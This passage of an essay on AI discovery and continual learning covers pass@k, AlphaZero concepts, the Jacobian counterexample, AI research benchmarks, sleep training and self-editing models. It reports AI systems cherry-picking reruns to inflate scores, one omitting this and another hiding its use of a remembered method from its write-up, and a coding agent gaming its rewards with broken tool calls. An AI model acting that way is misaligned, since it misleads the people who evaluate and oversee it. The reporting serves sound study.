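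The length limit explains part of the contrast, because it was designed to rule out the ordinary solution. With more room, the untrained models might have reached some of the answers step by step. Training added a shorter route that let the models solve problems within the limit. DreamCoder's named building blocks similarly shortened its programs.

### Why pass@k can't settle the dispute

A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually write almost any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of attempts. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the trained models' problems were beyond the base models. It doesn't work in the other direction. After no successes in 1,024 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, so "the base model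 never solves it" always means "not in the attempts we made". (Yue and colleagues also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, as is common, which can give a rare solution a probability of exactly zero in the test even though the model itself doesn't.)

Pass@k also counts a correct answer when the reasoning behind it is wrong or the answer is a guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64 percent of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. They found at least one solution with sound reasoning for five of six AIME problems that the base model rarely solved. Their results were similar on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

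Most importantly, pass@k doesn't show how a model solves a problem. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this using a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and found that trained models reused familiar branches in trees whose shapes were new to them, but had persistent trouble with certain lopsided trees.

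Better evidence comes from checking the steps and testing whether a method transfers to related problems, which is the behavioural test for structural learning. By that test, the circuit experiment shows that reinforcement learning can add a reusable procedure. The results of Yue and colleagues still describe what short, standard training mostly does. No model in these studies acquired a primitive that it couldn't have assembled from what it already knew. However, these models had at most 32 billion parameters and are much weaker than the systems that proved long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026.

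## Machine discoveries in chess, mathematics and AI research

A machine can do something that no person has done even if it has no concept that people lack. It may find a new result, such as a counterexample, using methods that every expert knows, or combine known methods in a way nobody had tried. To show that it has formed a new concept, we need evidence of a reusable idea that people or other programs can learn and apply to cases they haven't seen. Researchers have come closest to testing this directly in chess.

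### Ideas extracted from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It became stronger than any person, so it may use ideas that no human player knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in its neural network and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

The network represents each position as a long list of internal values. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these values, or a list of weights v that gives some positions higher scores than others. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and an inferior line from the same starting position. They then required

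v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the list of values on the preferred line and z⁻ the list on the inferior one. Many directions can meet this condition, so they chose one with small weights, most of them zero.

Suppose the network had only three internal values. On the preferred line they are (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and then (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), and on the inferior line they are (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) and then (0.2, 0.6, 0.1). The weights (1, 0, 0), which use only the first value, separate the two lines. The preferred line scores 0.9 and 0.8, and the inferior line scores 0.3 and 0.2. The researchers could then search for other positions in which the first value is high.

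A direction found in this way might be useless outside the position it came from, so the researchers tested whether they could teach it to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the moves associated with the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on positions that scored high for the concept, then tested it on other positions of the same kind. They kept the concept only if the student learned to choose the right moves there too.

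They also tested for novelty. They collected the network's internal values for positions from human games and for positions from AlphaZero's own games, and found the main directions of variation in each collection. They then tried to rebuild the concept from each set of directions:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games.

If the result is positive, the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The calculation resembles Amornbunchornvej's rule, which adds a direction when the existing ones leave too much error. But it measures only how AlphaZero's network represents human games, so it can't show whether human players already know the concept. A grandmaster might know an idea well but seldom get the chance to play it.

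### What the grandmasters learned

Four top grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts that had passed both tests. They then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or definitions for the concepts.

| Player | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | After, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
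| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain that large, although the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before.

The study had no comparison group that tried the second set of puzzles without instruction, so the second set may simply have been easier. The correct answers were also AlphaZero's moves, so the players may have picked up a general sense of what AlphaZero tends to play, which would raise their scores without giving them any particular concept. Testing them on puzzles from concepts they had not studied would have helped to distinguish this general sense from knowledge of a particular concept, as the untrained distortions did in the rotation experiments.

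The version of the study published in *PNAS* in 2025 makes the stronger claim that the researchers obtained "machine-unique knowledge" (quoted in New Savanna's *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero*, 2025). The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that AlphaZero's network contains patterns that are uncommon in human play and that experts can partly learn from examples. Some of these patterns may be familiar ideas used in unfamiliar positions.

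Another chess network seems to move away from human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. The researchers call the deeper representations alien. The fall in accuracy doesn't show that new concepts have replaced the human ones, though, because the network may have dropped information it no longer needed for choosing a move, as the Othello networks seem to have done.

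### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In mathematics, experts can examine the discovery itself. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with the work that led to the answer.

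The conjecture is about maps that take a list of numbers and produce another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Some maps can be undone locally: if we know roughly where the input was, the output tells us exactly what it was. The conjecture held that if this is true everywhere, the map can also be undone globally, without any hint about the input. With a single number this is easy to prove, because the only such maps are straight lines like 2x + 1. (The numbers here are complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers.)

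The counterexample takes three numbers and can be undone locally everywhere, but it sends three different inputs to the same output. The inputs are (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). The last of the output's three numbers comes from the formula

2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃.

For the second input, this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and for the third, −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. Anyone can check the other two numbers the same way.

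Such a map is very hard to find by trying out coefficients. Local reversibility requires the Jacobian determinant, a polynomial, to be constant. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in his What's new blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this polynomial could have had a degree as high as 18. It could then have up to 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish. (Tao gives 1,299, but his formula comes to 1,329.) Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients between them.

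Tao's explanation starts from multiplying polynomials. Take the cubic z³ + z² − 2z, which is zero when z is 0, 1 or −2. It is the product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which of the three roots goes into the linear factor:

| Root in the linear factor | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −z/2 | −2z² − 2z + 4 |
| 1 | (z − 1)/3 | 3z² + 6z |
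| −2 | (z + 2)/6 | 6z² − 6z |

Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to one cubic, so it can be undone only locally. Suppose we know that the linear factor's root was near 0. If the cubic changes slightly, the cubic's roots move only slightly, and the one still near 0 must belong to the linear factor.

Doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product the same, so Tao fixes the scale by requiring a quantity called the resultant to equal 1. (The factors in the table already meet this condition.) The resultant is zero when the two factors share a root, so the condition also rules out cases where the roots can't be told apart.

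The other detail is the number of dimensions. The two factors have five coefficients in total, and fixing the resultant leaves four degrees of freedom. Tao reduces these to three by considering only cubics in which the coefficient of z² is 1. The allowed pairs form a curved set inside a five-dimensional space, whereas the conjecture concerns ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that three freely chosen numbers describe every allowed pair, with polynomial formulas for converting the numbers to the pair and back. Substituting these formulas into the multiplication gives the counterexample, apart from trivial changes of variables.

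### What was new in the counterexample

Multiplying polynomials and taking resultants are standard tools, so the new part is the construction that combines them. The most surprising step is that the curved set is equivalent to ordinary space. Apart from symmetries, there are three kinds of condition one could impose on the cubics, and this step works for only one of them. Tao can verify the step by calculation but writes that he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

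The explanation is more reusable than the formula because it suggests looking for other counterexamples among products of other polynomials. A mathematician who had seen only the three output formulas would be unlikely to think of this. But people worked out the explanation after the map was known, so it doesn't show whether Fable arrived at the map by the same idea. Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations, so the explanation was not purely human work.

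In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that AI systems give answers without explanations. They show that a few simple properties account for the terms in the map, and describe the choice of coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction largely solves that problem, since it produces the coefficients as well as the terms.

Other results of 2026 also built on known methods. Peter Woit's blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions* describes a physics paper by Nathaniel Craig, written with GPT-6 Astra, about putting certain particles on a lattice in a mathematically consistent way. Martin Lüscher had solved a simpler case in 1998. Craig chose the problem, proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's result, and revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts. This led to a proof led by Astra, which supplied much of the rigorous argument.

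Existing methods may be enough to solve many neglected problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the open problems of Paul Erdős, wondered whether modern mathematics could solve many of the obscure ones, "often using techniques unknown by Erdős" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A program that solves such a problem may be the first to try the right existing method on it.

### Proofs as well as counterexamples

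Several of the many AI results in July 2026 were counterexamples. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* lists disproofs of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture, announced within ten days of the Jacobian result. These results might suggest that machines mainly search for odd cases, which would need less insight than developing a general theory.

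AI systems have also proved positive results, as Astra did for Craig's paper, but a proof can settle a famous question without introducing any idea that is useful elsewhere. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that mathematics has probably sped up but the value of AI's contributions is hard to quantify.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how large the gap between proving and explaining can be. The hypothesis is a 19th-century conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the proof by Claude and Alpöge first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. At one line per second, the first version would take 201 days to read and the second about 21 hours. Both versions pass the computer's check,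 but people have a much better chance of finding reusable ideas in the shorter one. DreamCoder's rule for building its library relies on a similar link between short descriptions and shared parts, although a proof can also get shorter just by losing repetition.

### Inventing a training method

AI research allows a stricter test, because researchers can ask a model to match a recent human invention. The research group Epoch AI ran such a test in October 2026, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked each to invent a method of training language models that beats a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which neither model had seen.

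Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed SDPO to overcome a weakness of GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether or not that token caused the mistake. With SDPO, the model answers a question and then receives feedback, such as an error message. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the program calculates how probable each token of the old answer is now that the model can see the feedback:

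advantage of a token = log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback).

In one example, a model must write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes a range that ends at "n + 1", which includes n, and the feedback is that n should be left out. Suppose the probability of "+ 1" falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when the model sees this feedback. The token's advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08, so training makes it less likely. A token whose probability stays the same has an advantage of zero. Training changes the weights so that the model gives the corrected probabilities without the feedback.

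On competitive programming problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score to 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for an improved version of GRPO, and it reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. But its main components were already known, since models could use feedback in their context and engineers trained models to match the probabilities of a stronger teacher. Hübotter and colleagues made the model its own teacher by showing it the feedback. A machine could therefore have passed Epoch AI's test by combining known methods well, without forming a new concept.

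Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it, but made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of Sol's method that counted achieved 15 percent, and Owen and Bye think Sol had copied that part from earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs and reporting the better scores. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

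### Models that already knew the answer

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were available. They did better than the earlier two, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra based its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO and searched the starting code for the name, though it didn't mention SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that they can invent such a method, since they may have remembered the idea from training.

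Even models that remembered the method, or had access to the paper, failed to match its published score. This makes the failures of Sol and Fable 5 harder to interpret, because a model might have implemented a promising idea badly and received a low score.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes agents that spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. They were impressed by some of the directions the agents had proposed, but the agents had quickly dropped these after testing them on poor or artificial data. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents' logs show that they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never changed course afterwards, which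 suggests that their main weakness was judging and developing ideas.

When the target is a single number, agents have done much better. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways a weak model could train a stronger one. On a scale where 1 means the stronger model reaches its full ability, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude copies reached 0.97 in five more days. But when Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was not statistically significant. Anthropic suspects that the way Sonnet 4 expresses its preferences may be involved, and notes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with. On new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in code.

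*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that wrote low-level code for the protein model AlphaFold. The code ran more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the task said the system's strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, by contrast, people contributed some of the deeper ideas, including a new training algorithm called Muon.

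AI can speed up research without forming new concepts. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the evaluation group METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from its own AI. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public report. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed more often at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at starting them (35 percent).

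### Why the same model succeeded and failed

The results from mathematics and AI research conflict most clearly for Fable 5. The model produced the Jacobian counterexample, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, but its training method brought no improvement. So a difference between models can't explain the two outcomes.

Selection explains only part of it. People hear about a conjecture when a model settles it, and seldom about the attempts that fail, whereas Epoch AI chose its task in advance and reported the result either way. After OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, a commenter on Understanding AI guessed that they came from at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures the company had tried. In June 2026, however, mathematicians at Harvard graded attempts at ten research problems fixed beforehand, and Johnson reports in *For centuries,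 math has been a human endeavor* that seven got a passing grade across four AI systems.

How easily and reliably results can be checked probably matters more. A computer can verify a proposed counterexample immediately, and a wrong one can't pass by luck. A new training method takes hours to try, gives a slightly different score each time, and may stop working on a larger model. AlphaZero also had reliable feedback, because the rules of chess determine who has won each game. It could learn from an enormous number of games, and any concepts it formed had to help it win.

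In chess, the grandmasters' scores suggest that a network can contain ideas that people can learn, though nobody has put those ideas into words. In the Jacobian case, people can state the idea precisely, but we don't know whether the machine ever represented it.

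## Language models that keep changing their weights after release

Most developers release a language model with one fixed set of weights, which every user shares until the next version. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, who works on the company's open AI projects, says one reason is that people trust a model that works the same way from day to day, and one that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Another reason is that new training tends to destroy old abilities.

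### Why new training erases old abilities

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as equally inevitable in today's language models.

Two weights are enough to produce it. Suppose a model's output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights are 1, so the model correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). We then train it only on a new case, the input (1, 0) with the answer 3. Gradient descent raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ alone, because w₂ has no effect on this case. The model now gets the new case right but answers 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answer in both cases, but nothing in the new training pointed towards them.

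*Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google Research, attributes forgetting to limited capacity. A network compresses its training data into a fixed number of weights, so it must eventually lose some old information to store new information. But the example shows that a network can also forget when it has room for both tasks.

One remedy is replay, which mixes old cases, or imitations of them, into the new training. With both cases in the data, gradient descent would find 3 and −1. UC San Diego (2022) describes a version in which researchers ran networks offline on noisy input, and the networks recovered tasks they had otherwise forgotten. Another remedy, regularisation, slows changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on. In the example, this protects the old answer but also hinders learning the new one.

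Designers can also add capacity, for example by freezing the two weights at 1 and adding a third weight of 2 that is active only for the new case. The model then outputs 1 + 2 = 3 for the new case and still outputs 2 for the old one. Nothing can overwrite the old answer, but the model needs a way to detect which cases require the new weight.

### Blocks that learn at different speeds

The Google researchers began with a different idea, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) explains. A transformer's attention layers hold the current text, and their contents change with every token. Its feedforward layers hold what the model learned in training and never change after release. Nested Learning fills the gap between these two extremes with a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates, so that fast blocks can hold recent material and slow ones can hold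 lasting knowledge.

The theory also treats a network's architecture and its training rule as the same kind of thing at different levels, each with its own rate of change. This makes the distinction between structure and parameters less clear, though people still chose the blocks and their schedules.

The group built the idea into a network called Hope. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports that, among models with 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged about 58 on benchmarks, compared with 52 for a standard transformer and 57 for Titans, an earlier design by the same group. Hope passes information from fast blocks to slow ones, but the number of weights stays the same, so this only postpones forgetting.

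### What happens while the model sleeps

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) added growth to the design. They released the paper widely in June 2026, and Google Research (2026) published a post about it on 27 October.

While the model is awake, it reads new material and its fast blocks take it in. Suppose one block updates its weights every 1,000 steps and the next one every 10,000. Each update to the fast block could overwrite what the block has learned, so the model goes to sleep first. It stops taking input, and the program goes through four steps:

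1. It calculates the fast block's new weights without applying them yet.
2. It activates a small group of unused parameters, called an expert, in the slower block.
3. It trains the new expert, and nothing else, until the enlarged model with the fast block's new weights behaves like the model did before.
4. It applies the new weights and resets any temporary experts in the fast block, so that their capacity is free again.

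In this example, the model sleeps ten times before the slower block updates its weights. Each time, the new material gets its own expert, so it doesn't have to displace the last batch. A part of the network called a router selects which experts handle each token, and this determines when the new parameters are used. Each expert is small because it consists of two thin matrices. In a network 4,096 units wide, an expert with an inner width of 64 has 524,288 weights, while one full square matrix has 16.8 million.

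The third step is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another. Engineers usually distil a large model into a small one, but here the smaller, earlier version of the model teaches the larger one. The larger version writes texts and learns from the probabilities that the smaller one gives to each token. Behrouz and colleagues found that this transferred the knowledge but that the model made poor use of it. They therefore added an exercise in which the larger version has to continue texts that the smaller one wrote, with the reward

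γ × (1 if the meaning matches, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer text),

where γ sets the balance between meaning and wording. If the original continuation is "the film was great" and the new one is "the movie was great", the meaning matches and one word in four differs. With γ at 0.5, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.875. If the wording differs too much, the second part of the reward drops to zero.

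The model then "dreams" by writing training examples about the new material, while each router adds a randomly chosen expert to mix in unrelated knowledge. The program selects the examples that would affect the weights most, plus a few at random, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. The model gets a reward for every example that improved a copy, so it learns to write more useful ones. This step builds on SEAL, a 2025 method in which a model writes its own training data.

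Activating an expert and resetting old ones are structural steps, while training the expert, updating the blocks and learning from dreams are parametric. In practice, the program can contain all the experts from the start and keep the unused ones switched off, much like the spare slots in Smith and colleagues' agent.

However, unlike AXIOM, this model adds an expert after a set number of steps, even if its data contains nothing new. The program never compares the evidence for a larger model with the evidence for a smaller one. A new expert therefore adds capacity in which a concept might form, but doesn't show that one has formed. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, Google also said in its October post that the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by people.

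### How much sleep helped

The most direct test of forgetting used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in the models' training data. Each model learned one language after the other, then translated phrases from both into English. A standard model that learned only from its context did well on each language alone, but after learning both it largely fell back to its original performance. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages. Hope retained more with each sleep stage the researchers added, and with three stages it did almost as well as when it learned each language alone. The test used only two languages, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a sequence of hundreds of tasks.

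To learn facts, the models studied passages from an encyclopedia-based test and then answered questions without seeing the passages. The table gives the share of correct answers after the models studied one passage or 200.

| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
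| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming, which added 13.2 points with one passage and 10 points with 200 passages. Transferring the material into new experts without dreaming added about four points over no training. SEAL did nearly as well as the full method because it also trains on examples it writes itself.

The few-shot test used simplified ARC puzzles and a model with one billion parameters. Sleep scored 80 percent and SEAL 72.5 percent, while a method that trains on examples not written by the model scored 10 percent and learning from context alone scored zero. But there were only eight test puzzles with five attempts each, so sleep's lead over SEAL is three attempts out of 40. The researchers had also left out puzzles that standard methods couldn't solve.

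Only the mathematics tests measure the effect of the new parameters separately. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 79.2 percent on AIME 2024 after sleep training, and 78.2 percent after sleep training without the new parameters. Training with GRPO instead gave 76.4 percent, and the original model scored 73.8 percent. On two other competitions, the new parameters added 1.1 and 1.2 points. These gains are small, and mathematics is a poor test of the main benefit of new capacity, because the model isn't learning a series of tasks that could overwrite one another. The same comparison on the language test would have been more informative.

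Sleep also helped with long texts. On BABILong, which tests reasoning over facts scattered through long documents, Hope stayed nearly perfect up to ten million tokens, while Titans dropped sharply beyond about one million. GPT-4 failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but that comparison favours Hope, which, unlike GPT-4, had trained on the benchmark's training data. All the small models, including Hope, did much worse without such training.

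Further tests on long documents exposed a trade-off. When the researchers made the slowest block update more often, the model retained less.

### A model that edits its own weights

In the sleep method, people decide when the model changes and which weights the training adjusts. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) left these decisions to the model, an open-weight Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. In an earlier experiment, a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, edited the weights of a small model. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

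Each session started with a report on how the model, Qwen, failed at mathematics problems. Its main weakness was that it often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. Qwen could write Python code to read and change its weights, inspect its internal values, and run itself up to 20 times. The software blocked gradients and other training tools, so Qwen had to choose every change by reasoning. It tested each edit by answering the same problems with and without the edit, using the same random seeds. In the main series of sessions, the software also tested the chosen edit once on 256 reserved problems, and Qwen then submitted or withdrew it.

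The model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions. Fan and colleagues tested these on 490 new problems with eight answers to each.

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3 in seven layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Weighted the last layer against a pattern linked to unfinished answers | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
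| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent, which is far too large a gain to be chance. According to the explanation the model generated, the edited setting makes these layers forget earlier text faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent, which is enough to explain the whole gain. The model probably became better at finishing its answers, and there is no sign that it learned new mathematics.

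The test on reserved problems was a weak guide to how useful an edit was, since the best edit and the nearly useless one had the same score. As The Rio Times points out, every session began with the original weights, so each edit replaced the one before it. Fan and colleagues write that the model's accuracy only rises over the eight sessions, but three unrelated edits would appear in rising order by chance one time in six.

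Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model never made an edit, and most of its code failed. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, got every problem wrong in its tests, and withdrew its edits at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't detect a loss of accuracy.

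Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The 27-billion-parameter model clearly made better use of its tests than the smaller models did, but the comparison isn't quite fair. All its successful edits came from sessions that capped answers at 4,096 tokens, which left time for more tests, while the smaller models had a limit of 16,384. Under that higher limit, the largest model withdrew its edit, so it neither harmed nor improved itself.

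In another task, the 27-billion-parameter model had to repair a copy of itself in which the researchers had replaced eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise. The copy got every problem wrong. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix by spotting a weight 1,397 times the typical size, then capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55 percent, so changing the other 19 lowered accuracy. The repair also raised accuracy on problems with pictures from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, although the model had tested the repair only on text.

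All these edits are parametric because the experiment required every matrix to keep its shape. The model could choose which numbers to change and why, but it couldn't give itself a new part. The sleeping model gets new parts, but it doesn't decide whether it needs them. On a small scale, AXIOM adds a part when its existing ones fail to explain something, which neither of these systems does.

### Whether the weights need to change

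Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. Engineers collect the data, choose the training methods and decide their order, so in effect people do the learning for the models. They think this explains why models often struggle in real use, since the world keeps changing and always contains rare cases, and no training set can cover everything.

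They propose a system with three parts. System A learns by observing, as babies come to recognise the sounds of their native language. System B learns by acting, as toddlers learn to walk. Each makes up for a weakness in the other, since observation alone can't easily separate cause from correlation, and trial and error takes a very large number of attempts. System M decides which kind of learning to use and what data to learn from, as engineers do now. The proposal is a research plan, and the sleep method covers only a small part of it, because people still set the method's timetable and training rules. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), from the NYU Center for Data Science, describes a world model for robots that LeCun also helped develop, which adapts to unexpected conditions during planning.

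*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, sets out the opposing case that changing the weights may be unnecessary, although its author, Dwarkesh Patel, bets against it. New employees often take six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of experience in its context and learn from it well, it wouldn't need to store that experience in its weights. A thousand hours of speech at 150 words a minute is nine million words, or roughly twelve million tokens, which is not far above the longest text in the BABILong test. But that test involves finding facts in a long text, which is much easier than learning a job from one.

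Researchers also disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

"Essentially nothing" fairly describes frozen weights, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that it understates what models can do. Text also has a practical advantage because people can read and correct it. Search Engine Journal points out that once a false fact is in the weights, nobody has a reliable way to remove it without damaging other knowledge.

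Changing weights makes the most sense for skills that are hard to put into words. Notes would be a poor way to pass on the chess patterns found in AlphaZero, for example. Changed weights also add no computing time to each answer, whereas a model has to process its notes again whenever it uses them. A system that learns on the job will probably need both, with notes for facts that may change and training for skills it uses constantly.

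### What released products change

Anthropic's Claude models keep text logs and notes as they work, and between sessions they can reread, correct and reorganise them. Anthropic calls this dreaming, a term Google uses for a process that changes a model's weights. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes tests with the video game Pokémon Red. In one, Claude wrongly noted that a building stood on the east side of a mountain, so it treated the mountain as already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. When the researchers ran the dreaming process, Claude compared its notes with the session log and corrected the mistake. It then crossed the mountain in just under 2,000 steps.

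More notes don't necessarily help. After about 10,000 steps of the game, the older Sonnet 3.7 had 413 files and one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. Fable is a much stronger model, which explains part of the difference. It also recorded only what it couldn't read off the screen, such as strategies it had tried. Sonnet's notes on the state of the game soon went out of date. It also once spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files.

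The coding tool Cursor keeps updating the weights of its agent, Composer, after release. Composer learns from billions of tokens of user interactions, and Cursor describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Software turns users' reactions, such as whether they kept an edit, into rewards, and reinforcement learning uses these to adjust the weights. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the system to March 2026 and notes that each version must be tested before release. Cursor reports that releasing a version of Tab, its code suggestion model, and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. After this kind of training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

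Composer shows that a company can keep retraining a released model, but the retraining is ordinary parametric learning under rules the company's engineers wrote. Composer learns from its users as a group, so it is still far from an assistant that learns one person's job. The gains were modest. According to daily.dev, users kept 2.28 percent more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied messages.

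Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. It sometimes made broken tool calls to avoid negative feedback, or put off an edit by asking unnecessary questions. A model that retrains every few hours can pick up such habits between safety reviews, and self-training can make a model less safe even as its scores improve. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend testing every self-modified model for safety as well as ability, and having a person approve it before anyone uses it.

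## How agents that modify themselves became less safe

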